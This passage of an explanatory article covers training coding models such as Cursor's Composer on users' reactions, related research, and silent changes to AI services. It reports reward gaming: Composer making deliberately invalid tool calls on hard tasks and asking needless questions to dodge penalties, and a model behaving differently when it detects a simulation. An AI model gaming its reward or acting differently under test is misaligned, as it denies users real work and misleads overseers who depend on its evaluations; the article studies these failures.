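where the slopes show how each quantity changes as the weights change. An answer with a positive reward moves the weights towards making that answer more likely, and one with a negative reward moves them the other way. The average on the right must be over answers that the current weights produce. Data that meets this condition is called on-policy.

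Suppose an old version of Composer often used scipy.histogram, programmers rejected those edits, and the next version mostly uses numpy.histogram. The old records still contain many of the rejected edits. Training on them again would keep discouraging a mistake the new version rarely makes, and would reveal little about the mistakes it does make. To get fresh data, Cursor has to release the new version and see how people react. For Tab, Cursor's autocomplete model, releasing a version and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

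The batches must be large because each reaction is a noisy signal. Dzhulgakov explains that in a simulation, a model can attempt the same task 16 or 128 times, and comparing the attempts shows which ones were good for that task. A real user sees only one attempt. If they delete the edit, the code may have been wrong, or they may have changed their mind. If a new version raised the share of edits that users keep from 50% to 51%, each version would need about 20,000 edits for the difference to reach two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out chance.

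A model also has to be good enough to use before it can be trained on real users. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, points out in the same podcast that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Cursor first teaches Composer to reason and use tools in simulations, and Dzhulgakov calls the later training on users a "cherry on top".

If the programmer from earlier sections deletes an edit because scipy.histogram crashed, the deletion can count against that edit in training, and a new version of Composer may be out the same day. But like a thumbs-down, the deletion is one reaction among very many and doesn't show which function was right. Training can make numpy.histogram more likely only if Composer used it in some of the recorded sessions. It probably did, because an agent can run its code, read the error and try something else. If many programmers ran into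 the same crash, the correction could reach all users within hours.

### What improved

Cursor A/B tested the method on Composer 1.5 among people using Auto. Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups and waited 10.3% less time for a response. Jackson and colleagues don't report the starting rates, the number of users, the margins of error, or whether any particular mistake became less common.

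These measures are also close to what the training rewarded, which was a problem with OpenAI's A/B tests of GPT-4o too. Still, a kept edit is better evidence than a thumbs-up, because a programmer has a good reason to remove code that crashes. A kept edit is weaker evidence about faults that take longer to appear. Composer usually gets feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, so an edit with a security hole that somebody finds a month later may have counted as a success. People may also keep a mediocre edit because fixing it is more work than leaving it.

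### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Composer calls tools to read files and run commands, and some of these calls are invalid. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls from the training data. Composer then learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which meant it never received a negative reward for those tasks.

If, for illustration, success earned a reward of +1 and failure −1, a model with a chance p of succeeding would get 2p − 1 on average by trying, which is negative when p is below one half. Examples with broken calls were discarded, which has the same effect on the weights as a reward of 0, so a broken call was the better option on hard tasks. The model didn't need to plan this, because each failure made a genuine attempt at similar tasks slightly less likely. Since probabilities add up to one, the alternatives, including broken calls, became more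 likely.

Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as negative examples. In the invented scoring, a broken call now gets −1, so trying is better whenever it has any chance of success. Jackson and colleagues don't explain how Cursor found the problem.

In the other case, Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions. Asking one is often the right thing to do, for example if a programmer hasn't specified how wide the bins should be. But part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Because of a flaw in the reward, Composer was never penalised for asking too many questions, so the share of responses with edits would have kept falling steeply. Cursor noticed the fall while monitoring this share and changed the reward to stabilise it.

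### Whether real users make gaming harder

Jackson and colleagues accept that real-time training gives a model more ways to game its reward, since it can exploit any flaw in how Cursor collects users' reactions, converts them into signals or scores them. But they argue that such gaming is easier to catch than in a simulation, where a model that cheats gets a higher score, because real users object when their work doesn't get done. They write that if the reward captures what users want, a higher reward means a better model by definition.

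That condition fails in the cases that matter, because a model games its reward where the reward differs from what users want. In both of Cursor's examples, users' reactions didn't stop the behaviour, and Cursor's engineers had to repair the reward. A programmer whose task ended in a broken tool call was presumably annoyed, but Cursor had discarded that example. Programmers who got needless questions may have been annoyed too, but their annoyance didn't outweigh what the model gained by avoiding risky edits.

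Cursor's monitoring tools also caught two workarounds in a simulated exercise, without any complaint from a user. *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes the exercise, in which the model had to rebuild a feature that had been removed from a program. In one case the model found a leftover cache file and worked out the file's format to recover the deleted function's signature, meaning its name and inputs. In another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface.

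Training on real users has a clear advantage over training in simulation. Cassano says that a model can sometimes detect that it is in a simulation and tries tricks there that it doesn't use in production. Training on real sessions removes this gap because the model is rewarded for what it does in production. Users can also expose problems that nobody thought to simulate. Their reactions are most useful when a failure is quick and obvious, such as a crash, and much less useful when they can't see the bad behaviour or when they like it, as many of GPT-4o's users liked its flattery. A fair test of Cursor's argument would be to train one copy of a model on real sessions and another in simulation, then have outside programmers look for cheating in both. Jackson and colleagues don't report such a test.

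### Whether newer versions still learn this way

The evidence conflicts on whether Cursor retrains Composer 2, released in March 2026, on its users. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes only training in simulated sessions. When asked on the podcast why Cursor didn't train on real users instead, Cassano said it was "also doing that" and was shipping a new version every few hours. In late April, a programmer complained on Cursor's forum that Composer 2 had become much worse within three days, and suspected the five-hour updates. But someone who was apparently a Cursor employee replied in the thread, *Extreme fluctuations in Composer 2 performance* (2026), that "the checkpoint is static" and called the updates a myth.

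Both statements could be true, though users have no way to check. The podcast seems to date from a few weeks after Composer 2's release, so Cursor may have stopped the updates before the forum reply. Or the updates may have applied only to Auto, while the programmer had chosen Composer 2 by name.

Cursor didn't mention real-time RL when it announced Composer 2.5 in May. It described a more precise way to correct a mistake, again during training before release. If the model tries to use a tool that doesn't exist, Cursor inserts a hint at that point in the context, such as a list of the available tools. The hint makes the model more likely to choose a valid tool, and Cursor then uses context distillation to train it to behave the same way without the hint. A reward for a whole session can hardly correct such a mistake, because one bad call among hundreds barely affects the score.

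The company's newer models come from joint work with SpaceX's AI division. According to Cursor's July announcement, *Introducing Grok 4.5*, training for that model included trillions of tokens of Cursor data, some of it from programmers' work with agents. The model has therefore learned from Cursor's users, but through an ordinary release rather than a five-hour cycle. Neither that announcement nor *Introducing Grok 4.7*, Cursor's page for a later model, mentions real-time RL. Cursor clearly retrained Composer 1.5 on its users' reactions and probably did the same with Composer 2 for a time. It is unknown whether Cursor has done so with any model since then.

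### When a safety test goes out of date

A safety test covers only one set of weights, so frequent updates also shorten the time its results stay useful. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's essay *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) says that when models keep learning from their users, test results have a "half-life", because every interaction can move the model further from the version evaluators saw.

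The essay uses an invented coding assistant, CodeBot, to describe how this could happen without an attack. When CodeBot refuses to write malicious code, some users reply that they are security professionals, and many of them are. If CodeBot learns from what satisfies people, it gradually refuses less. It could also learn more about breaking into computers from legitimate security researchers, or become more cautious only when a request resembles a test. Catastrophic forgetting could also weaken its refusals.

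Composer's rewards could plausibly discourage correct refusals, because a refusal leaves no edit for the user to keep and may well prompt a dissatisfied reply. Meta's reward model, trained on heart reactions, had a similar bias against correct refusals. Jackson and colleagues don't report whether Composer's refusals changed.

Composer differs from CodeBot in that Cursor stops to test each checkpoint before releasing it. Every version could therefore have its own safety results, even if it lasted only five hours. But the tests Cursor has described mostly measure how well Composer does its job. Besides CursorBench, the *Composer 2 Technical Report* lists tests of how the model handles ambiguous requests, follows instructions, writes clean code and responds to interruptions, and whether it edits code when the user only asked a question. A checkpoint could do well on all of these and still be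 more willing than the last one to write malware. Cursor may run safety tests that it hasn't described. It refers to safeguard evaluations for Grok 4.7, but those would cover later checkpoints only if Cursor repeated them.

Test scores can also mislead when the training data overlaps with the test. The Composer 2 report said that taking CursorBench tasks from engineers' own sessions completely avoided the risk that the model had seen them in training. Four months later, Cursor disclosed that it had accidentally included an old copy of its own code in Grok 4.5's training data, which gave that model an advantage on CursorBench.

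Cursor could also miss small losses, because it checks for a significant drop from one version to the next. If each new version refused malicious requests 0.1 percentage points less often than the last, a single comparison probably wouldn't detect the change, but at almost five versions a day the refusal rate would fall by about 14 points in a month. Comparing every version with the same fixed one would reveal the decline. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative similarly suggests limiting how far a model may drift from the version that evaluators tested, and requiring new tests if it drifts further. It also warns that a model could learn to pass frequent tests if they became part of its training. Cursor could reduce that risk by keeping test sessions out of the training data, which is easier when testing and use are separate steps.

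## Experiments in which a model trains on its own users' reactions

Cursor has published little about which of its users' reactions made Composer better and which made it worse. Researchers can study this more directly by training small models on the reactions of simulated users, because they know whether each answer was right. In these experiments, training on reactions often improves the model at first, but makes it worse when users are polite about a failure or can't detect it.

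### Early chatbots and hostile users

Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot with the persona of a 19-year-old American, on 23 March 2016 and shut it down 16 hours later because it was posting racist and sexist messages. People often describe Tay as a machine that learned bigotry from its users, and Microsoft encouraged that reading. Tay's website included the line "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour*. In a statement quoted in Snopes' *The Saga of Twitter Bot Tay* (2016), the company called Tay a machine learning project and said that some of its responses were inappropriate "as it learns".

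Microsoft has never explained in detail how this learning worked. New America's *The Perfect Tweetstorm* reports that the company built Tay's understanding of speech from anonymised public data and material by professional comedians. Many of the worst tweets came from a "repeat after me" function, which let any user make Tay repeat their words and required no learning. Others did not come from that function. When asked whether the Holocaust had happened, for example, Tay answered that it was made up, which could have come from other users' messages or from the original data. Nothing public shows whether Tay's weights changed during those 16 hours, so although the incident is good evidence that hostile users will turn up, it is weak evidence about training on their reactions.

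In 2019 Braden Hancock and colleagues described a "self-feeding" chatbot that made its own training examples from its conversations. When it estimated that the other person was satisfied, it kept that person's replies as examples to imitate. When it seemed to have made a mistake, it asked what it should have said and kept the answer. The chatbot improved even when it had started with 131,000 ordinary training examples. However, the people talking to it were paid crowd workers with little reason to sabotage it.

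Meta opened BlenderBot 3 to the American public in August 2022 and encountered less cooperative users. They could give a reply a thumbs-down and say what was wrong with it, and Meta collected this feedback for later training. The chatbot produced offensive replies within days. These probably came from its original training data and from web searches, because its weights stayed fixed during chats.

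Da Ju and colleagues at Meta compared ways to separate "helpers" from "trolls" to keep hostile feedback out of later training. The best methods used all of a person's feedback together, because a troll tends to mislabel many messages. Such a filter is much less likely to catch a well-meaning person who sometimes approves of a bad answer.

### A model retrained every night

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested what happens when a model trains on its own work every night. The study had 127 runs, the longest of which simulated a year. The models were versions of Qwen3 with 0.6 and 1.7 billion weights, small enough to run on a phone or laptop.

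In most runs the model was a shopping assistant in WebShop, a simulated online shop. Each day it attempted 30 shopping requests, and a simulated user reacted to each attempt. A "judge" then decided which attempts were good enough to learn from. Each night, training made the model more likely to repeat its actions from those attempts, and also reused some lessons from recent nights. An exam of 50 other requests, scored from 0 to 100, measured progress.

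The model's original weights never changed. Everything it learned went into an adapter, a small set of extra weights. The type used here, LoRA, adds the product of two narrow tables of numbers to a large one:

adapted weights = W + B × A

If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, B might have 1,000 rows and 8 columns, and A might have 8 rows and 1,000 columns. Training then adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million, so nightly training takes little compute. Removing the adapter restores the original model.

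The first experiment compared different judges, with five runs for each. The model scored about 13 before any training.

| Who decided what to learn from | What the judge used | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The shop's own scoring | The true result | 63.2 |
| A fixed rule | The user's verdict, read without error | 41.6 |
| The model itself | Its own steps and purchase | 27.0 |
| The model itself | Its steps, its purchase and the user's words | 23.1 |
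| Nobody (no training) | Nothing | 14.2 |

When the model judged itself without hearing the user, it learned about as fast as with the true result at first, and averaged 55 on day 7. It then lost about half of that in a week. (One of these five runs crashed early, so the averages cover four.)

Kongsilp also ran a year-long test of the version that judged itself using the user's words. The average score across five runs peaked at 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5, with three runs at zero. A run judged by the true result scored 61 on the last day. Changing the adapter didn't stop the decline, even with designs that froze older lessons to protect them.

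The most likely cause of the damage is training on failures that were mistaken for successes. Between 17% and 47% of the attempts that the self-judging models accepted were failures. But the comparison with using the true result as judge isn't quite fair, because with every other judge the model also got a second try at failed requests and extra training on the resulting pairs of attempts. That difference may have caused some of the damage.

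The skill was also very simple. Before training, the model bought something on only 19% of the exam requests, and its purchases earned an average of 67 points out of 100. After two weeks of training judged by the true result, it bought something on 99% of requests, and its purchases averaged 63 points. Multiplying the purchase rate by the average points gives about 13 before training and 62 after, close to the exam scores. The model had learned to finish a purchase but not to choose better products, and a model that "collapsed" had mostly stopped buying. A subtler skill might be harder to learn or destroy with a few examples.

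### When thanks counted as success

As an alternative to self-judgment, Kongsilp trained a second small model to classify whether the user's reaction meant success. This classifier did not receive the result itself, and it stayed fixed during each run so that the assistant couldn't influence the judgments. The first version worked fairly well with a simulated user who reacted plainly.

The next experiment used a more realistic simulated user, who sometimes gave up politely. In one case the assistant had bought nothing, and the user said "thank you so much for trying to help me!" before leaving. An improved version of the reader gave this reaction the top score with 92% confidence, and the failed attempt became a lesson.

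Three of the five runs with this reader fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. Each had trained on one to three polite goodbyes. The other two runs reached 55 and 57 by day 14.

A third version of the reader first checked whether the user had given a clear verdict on the result. On reactions recorded in the earlier runs, it misclassified 1.0% of polite complaints and goodbyes as success, compared with 15.8% for the second version. However, it recognised only 59% of plain acceptances, down from 70%. Four of its five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 achieved using the true result. The fifth collapsed after learning from a single polite goodbye.

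The four good runs then declined to between 9 and 22 by day 60. At most 10% of their lessons were failures, so bad lessons don't explain the decline. They had only about two lessons a day, compared with 20 or 21 in runs with the true result, but some runs with the first reader had even fewer and kept their gains for two weeks. Kongsilp doesn't settle on a cause and suggests limiting the true-result judge to two lessons a day to test whether having so few is enough to cause the decline.

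Across 97 runs, the share of failures among a model's lessons in the first two weeks had a rank correlation of −0.81 with its score on day 14, where −1 would mean that a higher share of failures always went with a lower score. The correlation is partly circular, because a model that has already collapsed produces only failures to learn from. It also comes mostly from differences between judges. Among the runs where the model judged itself, the share of failures was only weakly related to the score.

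The first night gives cleaner evidence, since all the models start at about the same level. Across the three versions of the reader, the model learned from a failed attempt that night in seven of 20 runs, and six of those seven ended at 3 or below. Of the other 13 runs, only one ended below 28, and the model in that run had never learned anything. A model learns so few lessons on its first night that there is little to offset a bad one.

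### When the user can't see the result

In WebShop, the simulated user always knew whether the purchase was right. Kongsilp therefore also ran an experiment on τ²-bench, a customer service test in which an agent changes bookings or orders in a database the customer can't see. Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the customer.

The reader interpreted these customers correctly, but many of the customers were wrong about what had happened. In about 80% of the conversations the reader accepted, the agent had failed and the customer had thanked it. One customer thanked the agent after it had failed to cancel their flights.

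How much thanks reveals depends on the task. If an agent completes a share s of its tasks, and the reader detects approval after a share a of the successes and a share b of the failures, then

share of approved conversations that succeeded = s × a / (s × a + (1 − s) × b)

Before any training, the reader detected approval after 50% of successful retail conversations and 6% of failed ones. The larger model initially completed 11% of retail tasks, and at that rate only about half of the approved conversations would be successes. For airline tasks, the reader detected approval after 6% of successful conversations and 30% of failed ones, so approval was a sign of failure. At a 25% success rate, only about one approved conversation in 16 would be a success. Approval may have been more common after failures because the right answer was sometimes to refuse the customer's request. These percentages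 are rough, since the reader detected approval in only 34 conversations.

After 30 days of learning from such reactions, the larger model's overall success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Its success rate on airline tasks, which it practised every day, fell from 25% to 2%. The smaller model's overall success rate fell less, from 21% to 15%.

The larger model also got worse overall when its lessons were chosen by whether it had actually completed the task. Its overall success rate fell from 23% to 13%, although it improved on airline tasks from 28% to 35%. About three quarters of its lessons came from airline tasks, because it succeeded at those most often. On telecom tasks, which it never practised, its success rate fell from 32% to 10%. Each condition had only three runs, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

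All the users in these experiments were simulated, and the models were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. The third reader was designed after the second had failed, and its labelling examples included a nearly identical polite goodbye, so its success in WebShop isn't an independent test. But the main problem on τ²-bench doesn't depend on the reader or the model's size. If the programmer from earlier sections thanks an assistant for code before running it, even a perfect reader of reactions can detect only that the code looked right.

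### Learning from what the user says next

A user's follow-up message can contain much more information than thanks or a thumbs-down. For example, "SciPy has removed scipy.histogram; use numpy.histogram" identifies the mistake and gives the replacement. Kleine Buening and colleagues train on such messages with a method called self-distillation, in which the model serves as its own teacher.

As before, x is the conversation so far, y is the model's response and o is the user's follow-up. The software gives the model x and o together, with a note that o is a future message that should guide the answer. For each word in the original response, it then calculates

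score of word i = log p(word i | x, o, earlier words, weights) − log p(word i | x, earlier words, weights)

The score is negative if the follow-up makes the word less likely. Suppose the model gave "scipy" a probability of 0.8 in its original answer, but only 0.1 with the correction in its context. The score is log(0.1/0.8), or about −2.1, and training makes "scipy" less likely at that point in similar conversations. Words that the correction doesn't affect, such as those explaining what a histogram is, get scores near zero.

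The full objective is to minimise

L = Σ_i KL( p(next word | x, earlier words, weights) ‖ p*(next word | x, o, earlier words, weights) )

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are identical. The star marks the teacher's probabilities, which stay fixed during each training step. When training succeeds, the model answers without seeing the follow-up roughly as it would have if it had seen it. Cursor used a similar method for Composer 2.5, but it inserted the hints itself instead of taking them from the user.

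The researchers used 14,000 real conversations with older OpenAI models, selected because they contained complaints, corrections or similar feedback. They also tried the same number of conversations chosen at random. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, a model with eight billion weights:

| Test | Before training | After selected conversations | After random conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer quality (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 49.3 | 51.9 | 50.7 |
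| Following instructions (IFEval) | 83.9 | 85.0 | 84.5 |
| Hard maths and coding (ArenaHard-v2) | 14.0 | 15.5 | 13.4 |
| Creative writing (ArenaHard-v2) | 13.7 | 16.2 | 14.0 |
| Knowledge (MMLU-Pro) | 62.5 | 63.3 | 62.4 |

The gains are small, but they came from ordinary conversations that nobody had rated. The users' follow-ups seem to have produced the gains. When the researchers trained a smaller model, Qwen3-4B, only to imitate the replies in the selected conversations, its score for answer quality halved from 37.9 to 18.9. Self-distillation raised that score from 37.9 to 46.1, but lowered the model's score for hard maths and coding from 9.0 to 7.8. None of these tests shows whether a particular mistake became rarer after users had corrected it.

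The method adapted much faster to a single user's taste. With a simulated user who liked short, casual answers, the trained model's answers beat the original's more than 85% of the time after 50 exchanges. When the user's preference reversed after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted. In another test, it learned three compatible preferences in a row and kept the earlier ones.

A model that adapts this quickly can also learn the wrong thing quickly. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that their method can't by itself distinguish a helpful correction from an attempt to manipulate the model. The method also treats some changes of subject as mild approval. That is often reasonable, but users may also change the subject because they have given up on an answer.

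### Deciding how widely a correction should apply

Some feedback should change every future answer, and some should affect only a few. If the programmer writes "that function is gone, and please explain it with a kitchen analogy", other users need the first half but probably not the second. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, developed a system called SLIFT that has the model split each message into parts and sort them into three groups:

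- Fix: something that every fully correct answer to the original request must satisfy, such as using a function that exists.
- Spec: an optional refinement that fits the request, such as the kitchen analogy.
- Null: anything else, such as an unrelated request or an unclear complaint.

The system trains two adapters. The first learns the fixes by self-distillation, with a penalty for drifting from the model's original behaviour. The second learns from the optional refinements. Given each new request and the first adapter's answer, it either leaves the answer unchanged or describes what to change. Neither adapter learns from the null parts.

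On MemoryBench, a test of learning from simulated feedback, SLIFT raised Qwen3-8B's average score from 49.2 to 55.9. Self-distillation on whole messages reached only 49.6. A different model scored 53.2 when fixes and refinements were kept separate and 51.1 when they went through the same adapter. This difference is modest, but it supports separating them.

The gains were smaller with feedback from real users. Li and colleagues had another model check whether the first feedback on each task was relevant, specific and actionable, and whether it identified a problem. Simulated users gave fully usable feedback on 97.0% of tasks, compared with 50.4% for real users. Matching the two groups for type of task hardly changed this gap. Experiments with simulated users, including those on fast personalisation described above, may therefore overestimate how much a model can learn from real users.

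### What different methods learn and forget

*RL Forgets!* and other studies had already shown that further training can damage earlier abilities. To measure the damage, researchers train a model on several tasks in turn and test it on all of them after each stage. If R(i, j) is the model's accuracy on task j after stage i, then

backward transfer = average over earlier tasks of [R(last stage, j) − R(j, j)]

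If a model scores 70% on a task just after learning it and 55% at the end, its result for that task is −15 points. A negative average means the model has lost more on old tasks than it has gained.

*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) uses this approach to compare eight methods on Qwen3-8B. In one experiment, the model learned to use software tools, then answer questions about finance, then answer questions about biology. In another, it had to learn facts that had changed on Wikipedia without losing facts that hadn't. In a third, it read companies' annual reports, one year after another, and predicted whether each company's share price would rise in the next 30 days. These were the broad patterns:

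| Approach | Did well | Did badly |
|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt after each stage | Learned quickly, including changed facts | Lost gains when the task changed; predicted later years poorly |
| Distillation from the model's earlier version | Added new skills while keeping old ones; did best on later years | Was slow to replace outdated facts |
| Compressing the context | Saved space and changed existing abilities relatively little | Learned few new skills or facts |
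| Online reinforcement learning | Learned changed facts best among methods that alter the weights | Got worse when the reward was noisy |

GEPA, a method of rewriting prompts, raised accuracy on the finance questions by almost 40%, but nearly all of that gain was gone after the biology stage. Written notes for agents may avoid this loss if the software can retrieve old notes when they become relevant again.

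None of the experiments trained a model on users' reactions, but the share-price experiment most resembles learning from users. Whether a share price rises is only loosely related to the contents of the annual report, just as a user's thanks may be only loosely related to whether the answer was right. Online reinforcement learning did badly with share prices as its signal because it sometimes reinforced the wrong answer.

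The results for changed facts are less certain than the others. When the researchers filtered formatting changes out of the Wikipedia edits and gave credit for partly correct answers, the two distillation methods did little or no damage to the model's knowledge of facts that had stayed the same. SDFT still didn't learn the new facts, but SDPO scored 0.22 out of 1 on the last set of changes, compared with 0.17 for the model before any training. The experiments also used only one fairly small model and often tested it on just 50 questions per stage.

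In the experiment with three tasks, a right answer in the wrong format scored zero, so a model that seemed to have forgotten biology may only have forgotten how to format its answers. Hou and colleagues describe research that found such "spurious forgetting" in other models, where the knowledge could be recovered.

Reinforcement learning often causes less forgetting than training on text from elsewhere, though it doesn't prevent it. The model learns from answers it has just produced, so the changes tend to stay close to what it already does. Among the many ways to solve a new task, this kind of training favours those that change the model's behaviour least, as measured by the KL divergence from the original model.

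Training can also extend the gains from notes. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (Dong, Ye and colleagues, 2026), models played two simple puzzle games without being told the rules and wrote down lessons from their games. Their success rate rose until more notes stopped helping. The researchers then trained the models to play without the notes as they would with them, which raised the success rate further. The improved models played again and wrote new notes. By the third round, one model's answers were also about 30% shorter. The games showed clearly what each move had done, while users often don't give such clear feedback.

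### Training during use

Inference ordinarily leaves a model's weights unchanged, but test-time training changes them. While the model reads a long text, it repeatedly predicts what comes next and uses its errors to adjust some of its weights. Each adjustment works like a step of ordinary training, but its effect may last only as long as the text. In-place TTT, one of the eight methods in the comparison, undoes these adjustments before the next input. If a user corrected a model in a long conversation, the correction could change some of the weights and influence later answers, but a new conversation would start without that change. In the share-price experiment, In-place TTT averaged 46.9%, slightly below chance, and didn't improve over the years.

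Other methods keep what the model learns. Hou and colleagues describe one called test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL), in which a model answers the same question several times and trains on the most common answer as if it were correct. TTRL needs no feedback from users and can improve results when the model is usually right. But if most of the model's answers to the programmer's question mistakenly recommend scipy.histogram, the training will make that mistake more likely.

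## When the service changes without having learned from its users

An assistant can also get better or worse for reasons unrelated to what its users have told it. The company may replace the model, edit the system prompt or change how long the model reasons, and its servers may develop faults. If someone has spent months learning where an assistant makes mistakes, what they learned may then no longer apply. Vishal Misra, a computer scientist at Columbia University, says in Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* that people come to trust a behaviour, it changes without their knowledge, and whatever they built on it starts to fail.

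### Three faults in Claude's servers

In August and early September 2025, three faults in the systems that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published on 17 September, describes them in detail.

The earliest was a routing error. From 5 August, Anthropic's software sent some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a forthcoming version with a much larger context window. At first, this affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across its servers misrouted many more, and the share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August.

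About 30% of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Even a small error rate can affect that many people. If each request had an independent 0.8% chance of going wrong, a user who made 45 requests would have a 30% chance of at least one error (1 − 0.992⁴⁵ ≈ 0.30). The actual errors were clustered because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the previous message, so one programmer could have a long conversation with a degraded Claude while a colleague noticed nothing. Among customers who used Sonnet 4 through Amazon's cloud service, the share of requests sent to the wrong kind of server never rose above 0.18%.

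On 25 August, a wrong setting on some servers began giving high probabilities to words that made no sense in context. A question in English could get an answer with Thai characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. This lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1, and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Anthropic doesn't say what share of requests the error affected.

The remaining fault was in the last step of inference, when the software draws the next word. Claude's software draws only from the most probable words, typically those that together make up 99% or 99.9% of the probability, and it used a fast, approximate method to find them. On 26 August Anthropic removed an old workaround for a related problem because it believed it had fixed the cause. The fast method sometimes left out the most probable word, and the workaround had been hiding this error.

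Suppose the programmer has told Claude that scipy.histogram is gone, and the model now gives "numpy" a probability of 0.90, "scipy" 0.06 and all other words 0.04. (These numbers are invented.) If the software excludes "numpy", it picks from the remaining words and repeats the old mistake, "scipy", 0.06 / 0.10 = 60% of the time, although neither the weights nor the context has changed.

This error depended on details such as how many requests the server was processing together, so the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic confirmed the error only for Haiku 3.5, but thought it might also have affected Opus 3 and some requests to Sonnet 4.

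Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic didn't open an investigation until late that month. At first the complaints looked like the usual variation in feedback, and the company's tests didn't show the problem, perhaps because its effect on scores was too small. A fault that affects 0.8% of requests can lower a test score by at most 0.8 points, while the standard error is about 1.3 points if Claude scores 80% on a test of 1,000 questions. Claude also often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read, and because the faults overlapped and had different symptoms on different platforms, the complaints didn't point to one cause.

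Anthropic had fixed the faults in its own products by mid-September. If a user had reasonably started to trust Claude less in late August, their record was then out of date again, this time making Claude look worse than it was.

### Changes to Claude Code in 2026

Programmers complained again in March and April 2026. Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) quotes a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, who wrote that Claude could no longer be trusted with complex engineering. Some users suspected that Anthropic had weakened it to save computing power, which the company denied. On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

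| Change | In effect | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Medium instead of high reasoning effort by default | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A bug that deleted Claude's earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| A system prompt instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

Reasoning effort is a setting for how much a model thinks before it answers. Anthropic lowered the default to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed to have frozen. In its tests, answers at medium effort were only slightly worse and came much faster. Anthropic explained the change in a message in the product and later reminded users that they could change the setting back, but most stayed on medium. The amount of reasoning had already become less predictable in February, when Opus 4.6 began adjusting it to each task, according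 to comments by Boris Cherny, the head of Claude Code, reported by Fortune (2026).

Claude Code normally keeps the model's reasoning in the context so that the model can later see why it made an edit. To save time and money, Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once if a session had been idle for over an hour. The bug caused the software to clear it again at every turn for the rest of the session, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. The programmer's message about scipy.histogram would still have been in the context, but Claude's reasons for its own edits would not. A user could easily mistake this for a model that ignores corrections.

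The new line in the system prompt told Claude to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more detail. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One of these tests showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

Each change reached different people at different times. Someone who never left a session idle for an hour would not have encountered the bug, and two unrelated experiments made the bug hard for Anthropic to reproduce at first. Anthropic's account of the causes is specific and plausible, but outsiders can't check the company's denial that computing costs played a part.

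A person's results can get worse because of several small faults, or because they have started giving the same assistant longer and more complicated jobs. In October 2025 OpenAI investigated complaints that its coding agent, Codex, had been getting worse. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports that the team found no large problem that would explain a steady decline. It did find that some older hardware performed slightly worse, and that a bug had made the model switch languages in mid-sentence in under 0.25% of sessions. The team also found that users were connecting more tools, and that more of their sessions had grown so long that the software replaced the conversation with a summary. Quality fell with each summary.

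### A different model under the same name

Companies also change the weights behind a product without changing its name. In April 2025, OpenAI changed GPT-4o's weights and restored the old ones within a week. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026) announced a newly tuned version of that model, meant to be more factually reliable and give more focused answers. Paying users still saw the name GPT-5.6 Sol. On the same day, OpenAI changed the default model for free users to GPT-5.6 Luna.

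The software may also choose a model for each request. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, a classifier screened every prompt, and some of those it flagged went to the less capable Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered. On the ProgramBench benchmark, the fallback rate was 100%, so a score would not have measured Fable's performance.

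Silicon Canals reports that Fable 5 also gave worse help, without notifying users, when it detected work on building advanced language models, and that Anthropic disclosed this only in the system card. WinBuzzer (2026) describes the restriction's target as suspected distillation, meaning the use of Claude's answers to train another model. Anthropic apologised after researchers objected that hidden changes could distort their evaluations, and said it would send such requests to Opus 4.8 with a visible notice.

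A usage limit can also trigger a switch between models. *The Silent Model Downgrade Problem* (Vaughan, 2026), citing an OpenAI help page, reports that ChatGPT Plus users got 160 GPT-5.5 messages every three hours, after which a smaller model took over under the same label. If so, heavy users would have received some of their "GPT-5.5" answers from the smaller model.

### Changed behaviour and lost ability

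In the best-known study of such changes, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) put the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. When they asked whether a number was prime, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. They had told the models to think step by step. GPT-4 did this in March, with answers averaging 638 characters, but its June answers averaged four, about the length of a bare yes or no.

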